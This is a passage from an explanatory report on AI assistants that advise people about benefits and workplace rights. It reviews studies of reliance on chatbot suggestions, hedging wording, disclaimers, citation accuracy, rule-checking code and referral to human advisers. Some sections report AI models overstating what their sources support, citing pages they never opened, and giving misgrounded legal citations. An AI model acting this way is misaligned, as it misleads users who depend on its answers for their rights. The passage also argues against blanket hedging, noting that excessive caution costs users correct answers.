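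In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles that help people apply for benefits. The caseworkers had about four years' experience on average. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) and was told not to look anything up. Thirty-one worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion next to each question. The researchers had picked the suggestions beforehand so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

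The questions came from a set of 770 that the team built around mistakes in real SNAP cases, such as unreported income. GPT-4 drafted them, professional SNAP auditors revised them, and two experts confirmed each answer. One question is whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. Clients who are disabled or at least 60 can, but other adults can't.

Caseworkers without a chatbot got 49% of the questions right, when guessing would have scored 20% to 25%. Those with the best chatbots, which were right at least 96% of the time, got 76%. Those with the worst, which were right 53% to 73% of the time, got 57%. For 35 of the questions, some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, and its effect depended on how hard the question was.

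| Questions | Right with no suggestion | Right after a correct suggestion | Right after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

On easy questions, a wrong suggestion from the chatbot cut accuracy from 75% to 30%, a fall of about three-fifths, though Gosciak and colleagues describe it as about two-thirds. Many caseworkers over-relied on the chatbot, following it when they would have answered correctly on their own. Under-reliance was worst on hard questions, where caseworkers whose chatbot was always right still answered only 65% correctly, although they could have got every question right by copying it.

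The caseworkers couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. There was almost no correlation (0.04) between the accuracy they perceived and the chatbot's actual accuracy. They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and their rate of agreement didn't change significantly with the chatbot's quality.

We can estimate from the table whether under-reliance or over-reliance loses more correct answers. A real chatbot for caseworkers, made by the company Nava, got 85% of the study's questions right. On 1,000 hard questions, a chatbot that accurate would make 850 correct suggestions, and caseworkers would still get about 275 of those questions wrong. Its 150 wrong suggestions would spoil only about 14 answers that caseworkers would otherwise have got right, because they knew so few of the answers. On 1,000 easy questions, caseworkers would miss about 124 answers despite correct suggestions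 and lose about 68 to wrong ones. Under-reliance loses more answers in both cases, although a wrong suggestion may do more damage to a client than a missed correct one.

These figures have several weaknesses. The fall to 30% depends on only four easy questions out of 35. The researchers also chose the most plausible wrong suggestions and the most helpful correct ones, and nobody had to work out what to ask the chatbot. Nava's chatbot scored only 76% on open-ended questions. More than a third of the caseworkers failed an attention check, though leaving them out gave similar results. Claimants, who know the rules less well than caseworkers, might follow a chatbot more often or distrust it more.

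The experiment varied whether the suggestions were right, not how sure they sounded, so it can't show which hedges work. But it does show that a hedge has to help people tell right suggestions from wrong ones. If it only makes them more suspicious of every suggestion, it will reduce over-reliance but make under-reliance worse.

### Experiments on wording

The most direct test of hedges, *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), asked 404 American crowdworkers eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the internet. Most also saw answers from an AI search engine, half of which were wrong. One group saw a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", on half of the answers. Another saw an impersonal one, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems".

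People who saw only unhedged answers agreed with the AI 81% of the time and got 64% of the questions right. With first-person hedges, agreement fell to 75% and accuracy rose to 73%. With impersonal hedges, agreement was 78% and accuracy was 68%, smaller effects that could have been due to chance. People who had no AI did best, with 74% accuracy, but the AI in the study was designed to be wrong half the time.

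These results suggest that both kinds of hedge can make people more careful, but they don't prove that "I'm not sure" works better than "There is uncertainty". The two hedged groups didn't differ significantly in agreement or accuracy. Within the impersonal group, agreement fell from 85% on plain answers to 71% on hedged ones, a larger drop than in the first-person group, where it fell from 80% to 73%. People in the first-person group reported searching the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the plain ones. They also became less willing to use the system in future.

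*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, tested many more phrases on trivia questions. Participants could accept an answer or look it up. They accepted answers introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, "I'm pretty sure it's" 52%, "I'm fairly sure it's" 68% and "I am certain it's" 96%. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" probably means little, because the percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests that each phrase got only about 25 responses.

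People almost stopped relying on trivia answers hedged with "I'm not sure", yet Kim and colleagues' participants still agreed with most hedged medical answers. The studies measured different things, and many participants in the medical study would have reached the same answer without the AI. The medical answers also followed the hedge with an explanation and links, and a persuasive explanation may weaken the hedge before it.

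Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people a model's answers to exam and trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models' internal confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations rated the right answer higher only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting mistakes.

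The researchers also had the models write versions that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". When they looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were much better at judging which answers to trust. But people didn't answer the exam questions any more accurately, because they knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Someone who learns that an answer about her benefits is doubtful has the same problem unless the assistant also tells her what to check.

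Numerical uncertainty scores haven't clearly worked better than hedges in words. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people difficult medical questions with answers from a language model. People who saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer became less confident in their own answers but were no less likely to agree with the model. Those who saw a score for each step of the reasoning did less checking of their own. A third group saw uncertain words highlighted in red and agreed with the model more often than people who saw no uncertainty information. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

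None of these experiments on wording concerned rights, and the participants had little to lose. A tenant whose rent depends on the answer might read a hedge more carefully than someone doing a paid quiz, or might be too worried to take it in.

### General disclaimers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) report the best result for a general disclaimer in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* They gave 400 people two logic questions from the American law school entrance test and asked them to estimate the number of beans in two jars. Participants answered, saw advice from GPT-4o that might be right or wrong, and could then change their answers. For one group, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it because "I may not have complete information about your context".

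On the logic questions, people who saw this disclaimer were better at following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. On the jars, it made no such improvement. The researchers also tried highlighting uncertain words and leaving the final answer for people to work out, but on the logic questions both methods tended to make people rely less on all advice, good or bad. (The logic questions test reasoning and need no knowledge of law, so they say little about questions on dismissal or benefits.)

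*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of how people use AI answers and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of the studies, medical students who saw the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" followed its diagnostic advice about as much as students who saw no warning. The disclaimer that Bo and colleagues tested gave people an instruction and a reason for it, which may be why it did better.

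The warning was also new to participants, who saw it four times in about ten minutes. A regular user of an assistant may see the same line hundreds of times. Bo and colleagues expect the effect to fade through alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a warning that is usually unfounded.

It's plausible that users stop noticing AI disclaimers they see often, but the direct evidence is thin. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) argues that they do, and that some users even take disclaimers as a sign of honesty. Its survey had only 52 participants and didn't measure the effect of seeing the same disclaimer repeatedly. The main question also seems to have confused people. Asked to rate the disclaimer's influence on them from 1 to 5, participants who had seen no disclaimer gave an average of 3.12, and those who had seen one in bold gave only 3.40. Measuring habituation properly would require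 following the same users for weeks to see whether they check fewer answers over time.

Disclaimers have almost vanished from AI answers, at least in medicine. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested a series of models on 500 medical questions, asking each question three times. In 2022, 26.3% of answers included a statement such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice". By 2025 the figure was 0.97%, and GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers.

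This is less alarming than it sounds, because the study didn't count advice to see a doctor, and it sent the questions directly to the models, so it would have missed a permanent notice at the foot of a chat window. The 2022 figure also comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which put disclaimers in 81% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medicines and drug interactions, where a mistake can be fatal. Users lost little protection when disclaimers like these disappeared, though a company may still want disclaimers for legal reasons.

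### Four hedges on one question

Suppose a carer receives a benefit of £80 a week, which stops in any week she is paid more than £200. She asks an assistant, "Can I do an extra shift on Saturday without losing my benefit?" The assistant has information about the limit but not her pay. About four in five people who ask this question are under the limit.

| Hedge | Answer | Evidence that it changes what people do |
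|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | "Yes, you can. AI can make mistakes." | Mixed results on logic puzzles, estimates and medical questions (Bo and colleagues; Blanchard and colleagues) |
| Vague "may" | "You may be able to do the shift and keep your benefit." | Similar phrases reduced reliance on medical and trivia answers (Kim and colleagues; *Relying on the Unreliable*) |
| Numerical probability | "There is an 80% chance that you can do the shift and keep your benefit." | A score for the whole answer didn't reliably improve accuracy on medical questions (Villavicencio and colleagues) |
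| Deciding fact | "You can do the shift and keep your benefit if your pay for that week, including the shift, is £200 or less." | No direct test, so the case for it rests mainly on argument |

None of these studies compared all four or tested any of them on a question about benefits, so the choice between them has to rest partly on what each sentence lets the carer do.

The disclaimer gives her nothing to check, and the "yes" in front of it claims more than the assistant knows.

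"May" at least signals doubt, but she can't tell whether the doubt is about the rule or about her. She might also read it as permission. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), a review of 20 studies found that people broadly agree on what most probability words mean, but not on what "possible" means. "May" is close in meaning to "possible", so people probably disagree about it too.

A number is more precise, provided it is accurate. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model on cases in which it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of them when it answered in words and in 80% when it had to give a number. But even an accurate estimate that the carer has an 80% chance of being under the limit is of limited use to her. It means that most people who ask are under the limit, but she could check her payslip to find out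 whether she is.

The sentence with the deciding fact lets her do that. If she normally earns £140 and the shift pays £70, she can see that £210 is too much. A colleague who normally earns £120 can see that she can safely take the same shift. The same sentence would make her more cautious and her colleague more confident, and the caseworker results suggest that people need both kinds of help.

Some indirect evidence supports this. In one of the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, people who were told where an AI system tended to fail became better at catching its mistakes in three kinds of task. Gosciak and colleagues also found that caseworkers, with or without a chatbot, did worse on questions whose answers depended on the client's circumstances, such as age or disability. Each test had only four such questions, but the result suggests that people can overlook a deciding fact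 even when it is on the screen.

Naming the fact has its own risks. If the limit fell to £180 in April and the assistant doesn't know, it will clearly state the wrong figure, and the carer will probably trust it. When the doubt is about the rule, the assistant should say that instead, for example, "I know last year's limit was £200 but haven't confirmed this year's." The carer also needs to know whether "pay" means before or after tax. If the answer depends on six facts, listing them all in one sentence will be hard to follow, so the assistant should ask her about them one or two at a time.

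A deployer could test all this fairly cheaply by showing the four answers to different groups of claimants, some just under the limit and some just over it, and counting how many in each group make the right decision about the shift.

### Is more hedging always safer?

A cautious provider might argue that its assistant should hedge every answer about rights. People overestimate how accurate these answers are, and a hedge takes only a few words. If the answer is right, the user wastes a little time checking it. If it is wrong, the hedge may keep her from losing a year's benefit.

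Kim and colleagues' results give this argument some support. In the group with first-person hedges, a hedge on a wrong answer raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%, while a hedge on a right answer lowered it only from 92.2% to 89.2%. The researchers placed the hedges without regard to which answers were right, so an assistant with any idea of which answers are doubtful should do better.

But the benefit depends on how often the assistant is wrong. In the same figures, a hedge gained 8.4 points on wrong answers and lost 3.0 on right ones. If both kinds of mistake harm the user equally, hedging every answer helps only when the assistant is right less than about 74% of the time (3.0 × 0.74 is roughly equal to 8.4 × 0.26), and does net harm above that.

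The stakes can greatly change how accurate an assistant must be before hedging every answer does more harm than good. If following a wrong answer is ten times as harmful as rejecting a right one, as might be true of advice to sign a settlement, hedging every answer helps until the assistant is right about 97% of the time. If rejecting a right answer is ten times as harmful, as it can be when an eligible pensioner decides not to apply, hedging every answer does harm once the assistant is right more than about 22% of the time. These percentages are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis of eight medical questions, but they show that a hedge can be the riskier choice.

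The caseworkers' results also support this. On hard questions, they lost far more by rejecting correct suggestions than by following wrong ones, and extra warnings could have led them to reject even more correct ones. Gosciak and colleagues recommend more research on warnings but caution that warnings might also reduce trust in accurate suggestions.

It would be better to put strong hedges only on answers that are probably wrong, but models can't yet pick those answers out very well. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) estimates that a model which is wrong 25% of the time would have to discard more than half of its valid answers to bring its error rate down to 5%. If it hedged those answers heavily instead of discarding them, more than half of its correct answers would carry a strong warning, and users might reasonably start to ignore the warnings.

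Models also don't always hedge when it matters most. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Jackson and colleagues, who found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious. Telling a model to hedge more often won't necessarily correct that.

Users also differ in how they respond. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports an experiment in which some people checked every answer from a chatbot and others never saw a reason to check any. More hedging can't make the first group more careful, and it may put them off correct answers. The second group may need something more specific than a hedge. Participants also agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot had a warm tone, so a friendly style could cancel out some of the caution in the words.

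Extra hedges also make an answer harder to read. If five paragraphs each contain a caveat, the carer may miss the one about £200, which is the only one she needs. Steyvers and colleagues' finding about long explanations suggests that the added length may also make the answer seem more trustworthy, even when the extra text gives reasons for doubt. Nobody seems to have tested that on caveats alone. Either way, it would be sensible to put the deciding fact in the first sentence.

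Constant hedging is hardest to defend when someone has to decide today. Suppose the carer's manager wants an answer by six on Friday evening, and the benefits office is closed until Monday. If the assistant only tells the carer that it can't be certain and she should check with the office, she will have to guess. She could settle the question in a minute if the assistant told her the deciding fact and she knew what she would earn.

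If her hours vary and she doesn't know, the assistant can still tell her what a mistake would cost. If she takes the shift and stays under the limit, she is £70 better off, ignoring tax. If she goes over, she gains £70 in pay but loses £80 in benefit, leaving her £10 worse off. She should probably take the shift even if the chance of staying under the limit is as low as one in five, as long as she reports her pay promptly so that the £80 doesn't become a debt.

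## Citing sources and checking the rule before answering

If an assistant tells a carer that her benefit stops when she earns more than £200 a week, she needs to know that £200 is still the limit. "Duty of care" here means a standard of conduct under which an assistant should check the rule before it answers and show the user its source.

A good citation lets the carer read the rule herself and see which year's version the assistant used. If an official later disagrees, she can point to the passage, which is more persuasive than saying a chatbot told her. But a link can lead to a real page that doesn't support the answer, as in Moffatt's case. New York's chatbot got the rule on workers' tips wrong despite drawing on official pages. Even a page that supports the answer may not bind the agency that published it, as Richmond found with his official form.

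### Citation precision and recall

Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statements they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of factual statements that their citations fully support. The Open Data Institute measured precision and recall differently, by comparing an answer with a reference answer.

| Statement | Citation | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|
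| Your employer must pay you within seven days | The wages statute | Yes |
| Unused holiday counts as wages | The wages statute | Yes |
| You can claim interest if the payment is late | None | No source |
| You have six months to complain | A tribunal page that gives three months | No |

Two of the three citations support their statements, so precision is 67%. Two of the four statements have full support, so recall is 50%. If the assistant had cited a source only for the first statement, its precision would have been 100% but its recall only 25%.

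Neither score shows that the mistake is in the deadline, and a wrong deadline could make her lose the claim. An answer can also score 100% on both and be wrong, if all its citations are to last year's rules.

### How often citations fail

For *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) put 1,450 questions to each of four AI search engines in early 2023 and had people check the citations. On average, 51.5% of sentences were fully supported by their citations, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Bing Chat had the most accurate citations but the lowest usefulness rating (4.34 out of 5), while YouChat had the least accurate citations and the highest rating (4.62). Four engines with such close ratings are too few to establish a general trade-off between accuracy and perceived usefulness. A trade-off is plausible, though,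 because Bing often copied its sources closely, which kept its citations accurate even when the copied text had little to do with the question.

Tools built for lawyers had similar problems. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested its tool and two from Thomson Reuters on 202 legal questions between March and May 2024. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or "misgrounded", meaning correct but citing a source that didn't support it. The LexisNexis tool and one Thomson Reuters tool each hallucinated on more than a sixth of the questions, and the other Thomson Reuters tool, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, on a third. LexisNexis has since released a new version.

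The LexisNexis tool once described a Missouri law against sleeping on state land as if it were in force, and cited *Byrd v State*. The case is real, but Missouri's Supreme Court struck the law down in it. A user who checked only that the case existed would have missed the error. The Westlaw tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing anything. Magesh and colleagues suspect that its software was hiding citations to overruled cases. If so, the statements most likely to be wrong would also be the hardest to check.

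Invented sources are now rare in ordinary use. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and put 1,000 of the users' questions directly to the companies' models. They found that 1% to 2% of the cited links were invented, but the citation next to a claim supported it only 30% to 46% of the time. Other pages the assistant had found, not all of them cited, supported many of the remaining claims. At least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in any of the pages, and these tended to be less accurate.

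In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, more than 94% of the links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic. The page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. This test may have been too harsh, because the software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark with much better results, from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search.

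The true accuracy rate of citations for questions about benefits is unknown. Even at 94%, an answer with ten citations would have a 46% chance of containing at least one bad one, if the errors were independent.

### Reading the page first

Assistants often cite pages they haven't opened, which is probably one reason for bad citations. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) found that GPT Luna 5.6 opened 19% of the pages it cited in research reports, and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%. Luna worked mainly from search extracts, which were typically about 585 characters long. An extract that short could include an earnings limit but omit the exception two paragraphs later.

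Luna and Sonnet both often drew conclusions stronger than their sources justified. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave them the full text of the pages and told them to match their claims to the evidence, the share of seriously overstated claims fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet. Either step alone had a much smaller effect. The questions were about scientific research, and a model did the scoring. A person who checked a sample agreed with 62% of its findings of serious overstatement, so the percentages are rough. The improvement is still large enough that a deployer should try the same two steps on questions about rights.

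An assistant needs to read the sources it cites, however many searches it runs. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool uses from 2 to 150, the share of cited claims that the sources supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. A question about an earnings limit usually needs one current official page, and perhaps the regulation behind it. The assistant should open the page, find the passage, and check its date and where it applies before writing the answer.

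Some assistants may not search at all. On the same 1,000 questions, Amani and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 searched the web for 14% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83%. Searching made GPT-5.3's answers more accurate but Claude's slightly less so, so a high search rate isn't a good sign in itself. A deployer should still require a search for anything that changes each year, such as a benefit rate. Instructions affect how often a model searches. An older OpenAI model, o4-mini, searched for 478 of the questions instead of 634 when it received the instructions written for GPT-5.3.

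### Do users open the sources?

Links can make a wrong answer more convincing. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports an experiment in which 4,927 US adults rated AI answers to questions on public affairs and health, such as whether AI will replace jobs. People trusted the answers more when they came with reference links, even when the links were invented. The effect was significant for only three of the nine topics, and it was stronger for people without a college degree. The study measured trust, not whether people acted on the answers.

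Most people don't check the sources an AI cites. In a user study reported in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), people hovered over ChatGPT's references about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12% of the time, and both rates were lower for the other assistants. Satisfaction was high even with Qwen, whose references were less accurate.

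*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes an experiment in which checking the sources made people better at judging when to rely on an answer, although they still followed some wrong ones.

Showing people the evidence may help more than giving them a link. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that displayed the steps and results of a data analysis. These citations led people to rate correct claims as more accurate and incorrect ones as less accurate. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who saw relevant passages from a document accepted fewer of the AI's answers than people who had only the document, while people who saw an explanation written by a model accepted more. Some of the lower acceptance may be under-reliance, but a user who sees the passage can at least compare it with the answer, and most users will never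 see it if it is behind a link.

### What a citation for a right should contain

Suppose a café worker in an imaginary province called Norland asks in June 2026 whether her employer has to pay her for cleaning up after closing. A poor citation would look like this:

> Yes, your employer has to pay you for cleaning up after closing. (Source: Norland Labour Office)

The link leads to the office's home page. The answer may be correct, but she can't tell which rule it relies on or whether the rule is current, and her manager could easily dismiss it. A good citation gives her much more:

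> Yes, if your employer requires it. Under section 12 of Norland's Wages Act, in force since 1 April 2026, "cleaning required by the employer is working time". The Labour Office's online guide, last updated in January, still lists the first 15 minutes as unpaid. The Act overrides the guide, but your manager may be using the old rule.

With the section number, she can see that the answer rests on a statute, and she or an official can find it quickly. The assistant can also cite official guidance, which is often easier to read, as long as it makes clear that this is guidance. Naming the province would let her notice if the answer was based on another place's rules. Including the date would let her notice if it was based on rules that have not started yet, as the summary Sam read was.

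The quoted passage shows her that the answer depends on whether she was asked to stay behind and clean. If she wasn't, she may not be entitled to pay for that time. The note about the guide prepares her for a manager who has read it. Singha Roy and colleagues found that assistants tend to merge mixed evidence into one confident conclusion, so they may well leave such conflicts out. A deployer should therefore tell its assistant to report conflicts between official sources. If the assistant can't tell which source prevails, it should say so and suggest that she ask the Labour Office in writing.

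### Leaving the calculation to code

An assistant can cite the right rule and still apply it wrongly. Some systems therefore leave the calculation to ordinary code, which always gives the same result for the same inputs.

*PeerCoPilot* (Mo, Raman and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for staff at a New Jersey organisation that helps people with mental health and addiction problems. A staff member describes a client's situation, and GPT-4 extracts facts such as age, monthly income and savings. The system then checks whether the client is likely to qualify for each benefit, using formulas that the researchers translated by hand from government websites. GPT-4 includes the result in its reply.

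All nine staff members in one trial were willing to use PeerCoPilot. Mo and colleagues evaluated its usability and the services it recommended, but don't report how often its eligibility results were right. GPT-4 could still record take-home pay as income before tax, or misstate a correct result in the reply. Someone also has to update the eligibility formulas whenever a limit changes.

*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) describes a system that uses code to check explanations officials have already given. The system covers CalFresh, California's version of the federal food benefit. OpenAI's o1 model translates the state's regulations into logical rules, each linked to its section number, and then translates the county's explanation into the same form. Software adds the facts of the case. A solver, a program that tests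 whether a set of statements can all be true together, then looks for contradictions and identifies the sections involved.

San Diego County moved to stop a man's benefits from 31 July 2020 because his income was too high. He earned $336 every two weeks at a shop and received $900 every two weeks in unemployment benefit. The county multiplied both by 2.167 to get monthly figures of $728.11 and $1,950.30. The total was $2,678.41, above the $2,082 limit used in Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla's worked example. In their example, the solver found the county's explanation consistent with the rule. When they changed the decision to "eligible" but kept the explanation, the solver reported a contradiction and identified the right section.

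They tested 50 cases this way, each with the real decision and a reversed one, and the solver's verdicts were about 98% accurate. This was a fairly easy test, because an explanation that someone earns too much obviously contradicts a decision to pay them. The test doesn't show whether the system would detect a wrong income figure. A deployer could use the same method to check an assistant's draft answers, but nobody seems to have tested that.

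The San Diego case shows how errors could still occur. The hearing decision lists two income limits for that year, $1,354 for ordinary households and $2,082 for those that qualify by a broader route. The county used the lower one in its calculation. The man's income was above both, but for someone with $1,700 a month, the choice of limit could decide the case, and a solver given the wrong limit would confirm the wrong answer.

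The rules also require counties to use the income a person can reasonably expect. The man said his unemployment benefit might end that month, so someone had to judge whether it would continue. Multiplying a two-week figure also assumes steady income, an assumption that caused great harm in Robodebt.

The most serious error would come from a missing fact. The man testified that he had been told his unemployment benefit wouldn't count as income. If he had believed this and mentioned only his wages to an assistant, the code would have compared $728.11 with the limit and classified him as eligible. The assistant should ask about other income and show him what it has counted before giving a result. It should also cite section 63-502.142 of the state's manual, which lists unemployment compensation as income, so he could see that he had been misinformed.

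## When and how to hand over to a person

An assistant can read the right page and do the sums correctly but still be unable to settle a question. For example, when San Diego County moved to stop one man's food benefits, he needed a person who could look at his file. No court has yet required an assistant to refer users to such a person, so "duty of care" here again means a standard of conduct. It covers when to hand over, to whom, and what the user should do while waiting.

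### Refusing, referring and transferring

An assistant that refuses a question does nothing further. If it refers the user, it names someone who can help, but the user has to contact them and explain the situation again. In a transfer, the assistant or its deployer sends the case and the facts already collected to someone else, who takes over.

Live chat staff at New Mexico's benefits agency could give general information but couldn't change anyone's case, so they sent many clients away to wait on the phone. Code for America's *Shoulder to Shoulder* describes a six-week pilot that let the staff transfer these clients to a caseworker almost instantly. Code for America, which helped run the pilot, doesn't report how many clients got what they needed. But the transcripts showed that many only wanted a copy of their award letter, and the agency found a way for the general staff to issue it themselves,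 which is better than handing the client over.

Handing over to a live person helps little if that person can't see the user's case. In New York, nearly half the people who used Wanda, the chatbot for a food programme serving mothers and young children, thought they were starting an application. The state tried adding live chat, according to Code for America's *Designing Chatbots That Improve the Experience of Accessing Benefits*, but local agencies ran the programme and the chat staff couldn't see the agencies' systems, so they often had to refer people a second time. The state decided to improve Wanda instead.

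Some people in GOV.UK Chat's pilots wanted an adviser who could see their personal details. GOV.UK Chat doesn't offer this either, but Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes plans to connect users to departmental staff. The team also found that the assistant failed to answer some questions only because users had phrased them unclearly. The assistant now asks a clarifying question first, and answers 88% of the questions within its scope.

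A general-purpose assistant can rarely transfer a case, but it can write a summary for the user to take with her. The summary should give the dates, who said what, the documents she has, the deadline and the remaining question, and it should separate what she said from what the assistant assumed. She needs to check it before anyone else sees it, because an adviser may take a wrong date for her own account. Money Advice Trust's *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters* reports on more than 500 letters that a debt charity generated with AI to summarise advice to clients. Over 45% were ready to send, a further 47% needed minimal edits, and up to 8% needed more.

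### Who can take the case

| Recipient | What it can do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding agency | Correct its records, confirm the rule, make the decision | Often gives no advice, and may be the other side in the dispute |
| Union | Advise a member and deal with the employer | Usually helps members only |
| Free advice service | Advise on the user's own case | Eligibility rules, local boundaries, waiting times |
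| Lawyer | Advise, negotiate and represent her | Cost |

The Fair Work Commission decides Australian dismissal claims, but it won't tell a worker whether to make one or give an opinion on her situation, according to its *Question?* page. Its free legal scheme, described on its *Workplace Advice Service* page, excludes anyone who belongs to a union or already has a lawyer. Westjustice offers free help, but only in Melbourne's western suburbs, according to its *Employment and Equality Law*. Sending a union member to the Workplace Advice Service delays her by a few days, so an assistant should ask about union membership and location before it suggests a service.

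### Six triggers

In all the cases below, the assistant should still give whatever answer it has, because the user may never reach the person it names.

If a deadline applies, the assistant should raise it while the user still has time to get an appointment with an adviser, even if the user asked about something else. An adviser can correct a wrong opinion later but often can't rescue a late claim. Legal Aid NSW's *What are general protections?* warns that the Commission usually accepts late applications only in exceptional cases.

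**An irreversible step**, such as resigning or signing a settlement, is a reason to hand over to a person. Waiting another day usually does little harm, but once the worker has signed, even a very good adviser may be unable to help. A lawyer can also ask the employer for better terms, which an assistant can't. The exception is someone in danger at work, who shouldn't stay there while waiting for an appointment.

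When an agency accuses a claimant of fraud, it can use what she writes against her. An assistant will readily draft a frank, apologetic explanation, but one careless phrase about what she knew could look like an admission. She should see a lawyer or free adviser before she explains anything. She can't ignore the letter, though, because an agency may treat silence as guilt, as claimants said Michigan's software did. The assistant can help her find the reply date, ask for the evidence and request more time.

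**Disputed facts.** The assistant hears only one side. If a worker says nobody ever warned her and her manager has a signed note of a warning, a better model won't settle which account is true. But many disagreements don't affect the result, so the assistant can work out the answer under each version of events and hand over to a person only if the answers differ.

**A conflict with an official or a lawyer.** Either side may be wrong, as the official was in Hansen's case and the assistant was in the Aldi worker's. An official may have the file and a lawyer may know facts that the user never typed in, so the assistant shouldn't simply insist, but it shouldn't give way at once either. It should show the user the passage it relied on and help her ask, in writing, which rule the other person is applying. Asking another assistant doesn't settle the matter. Hall & Wilcox note that the Commission's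 new rules for AI-assisted documents require a person, not another AI tool, to do the checking.

An assistant may be unsure of many things that don't affect the outcome of a case. If it is unsure about a point that decides the case, and neither a search nor a question to the user resolves the doubt, it can use the threshold formula to determine whether handing over to a person is worth more than answering plainly.

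Together, these triggers would catch most serious questions about rights, and advisers couldn't cope if every user went to them for help. When help is scarce, users facing deadlines or irreversible steps should probably come first, because nobody can repair their losses later.

### File now, then check

The protective step, filing before getting advice, reduces the harm from delay. The user works out the filing deadline, submits the shortest truthful form that preserves her right to proceed, and keeps proof of filing. She then gets advice and either continues or withdraws by a date she has set.

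On its enquiry page, the Commission asks dismissed workers not to wait for a reply if waiting would make their application late. It aims to reply within five business days. Neither sending an enquiry nor asking the Workplace Advice Service for a lawyer starts a claim. A worker who contacts both on day 17 of the 21-day limit and waits for replies before applying could lose her right to claim.

Filing is fairly cheap. The Fair Work Commission's *Increase to the application fee for 2026–27* (2026) sets the fee at A$92.70, and its *Form F2*, the unfair dismissal form, lets a worker ask for a waiver for serious hardship if she does so when she files. Suppose a successful claim would bring her A$5,000. Ignoring her time, filing is worth the full fee if her chance of success is above about 2%. She should take the address for lodging from the form. The Aldi worker had to pay for continuing the case,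 not for filing it.

Filing a new application can sometimes harm the person who files it. Americans who receive food benefits under SNAP have to send in periodic reports and renew their eligibility, and their payments often stop because of a paperwork problem. The natural reaction is to reapply, but Guarino explains in *Using AI to help SNAP recipients diagnose and restore lost benefits* that a new application restarts a 30-day processing period. Reapplying can therefore delay the money by up to a month when a missing signature or payslip might have been enough. In California, people can send one of the reports a month late and still have their benefits reinstated, so the late report is the right protective step there. An assistant that had learned "when in doubt, apply" as a general rule would give harmful advice in these cases.

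Filing can also be dangerous for someone who still works for the employer, like the care worker whose visa depends on her job. A worker who is about to resign or sign a settlement can protect herself by asking for more time, but not by filing any form.

Unnecessary claims also burden other people. The Commission's workload has grown by over 70% in three years, and its president attributes this mainly to AI. According to Hall & Wilcox, the Commission's research found that AI reduces the effort that once led some people to drop a claim, and makes those who proceed overconfident. One employer reported nearly ten times as many contested dismissals as in early 2024. If assistants told every dismissed worker to file, workers with good claims would wait longer. "File now" is good advice when there is real doubt and little time, and it should come with a date for deciding whether to withdraw.

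### Trials of AI help with a person behind it

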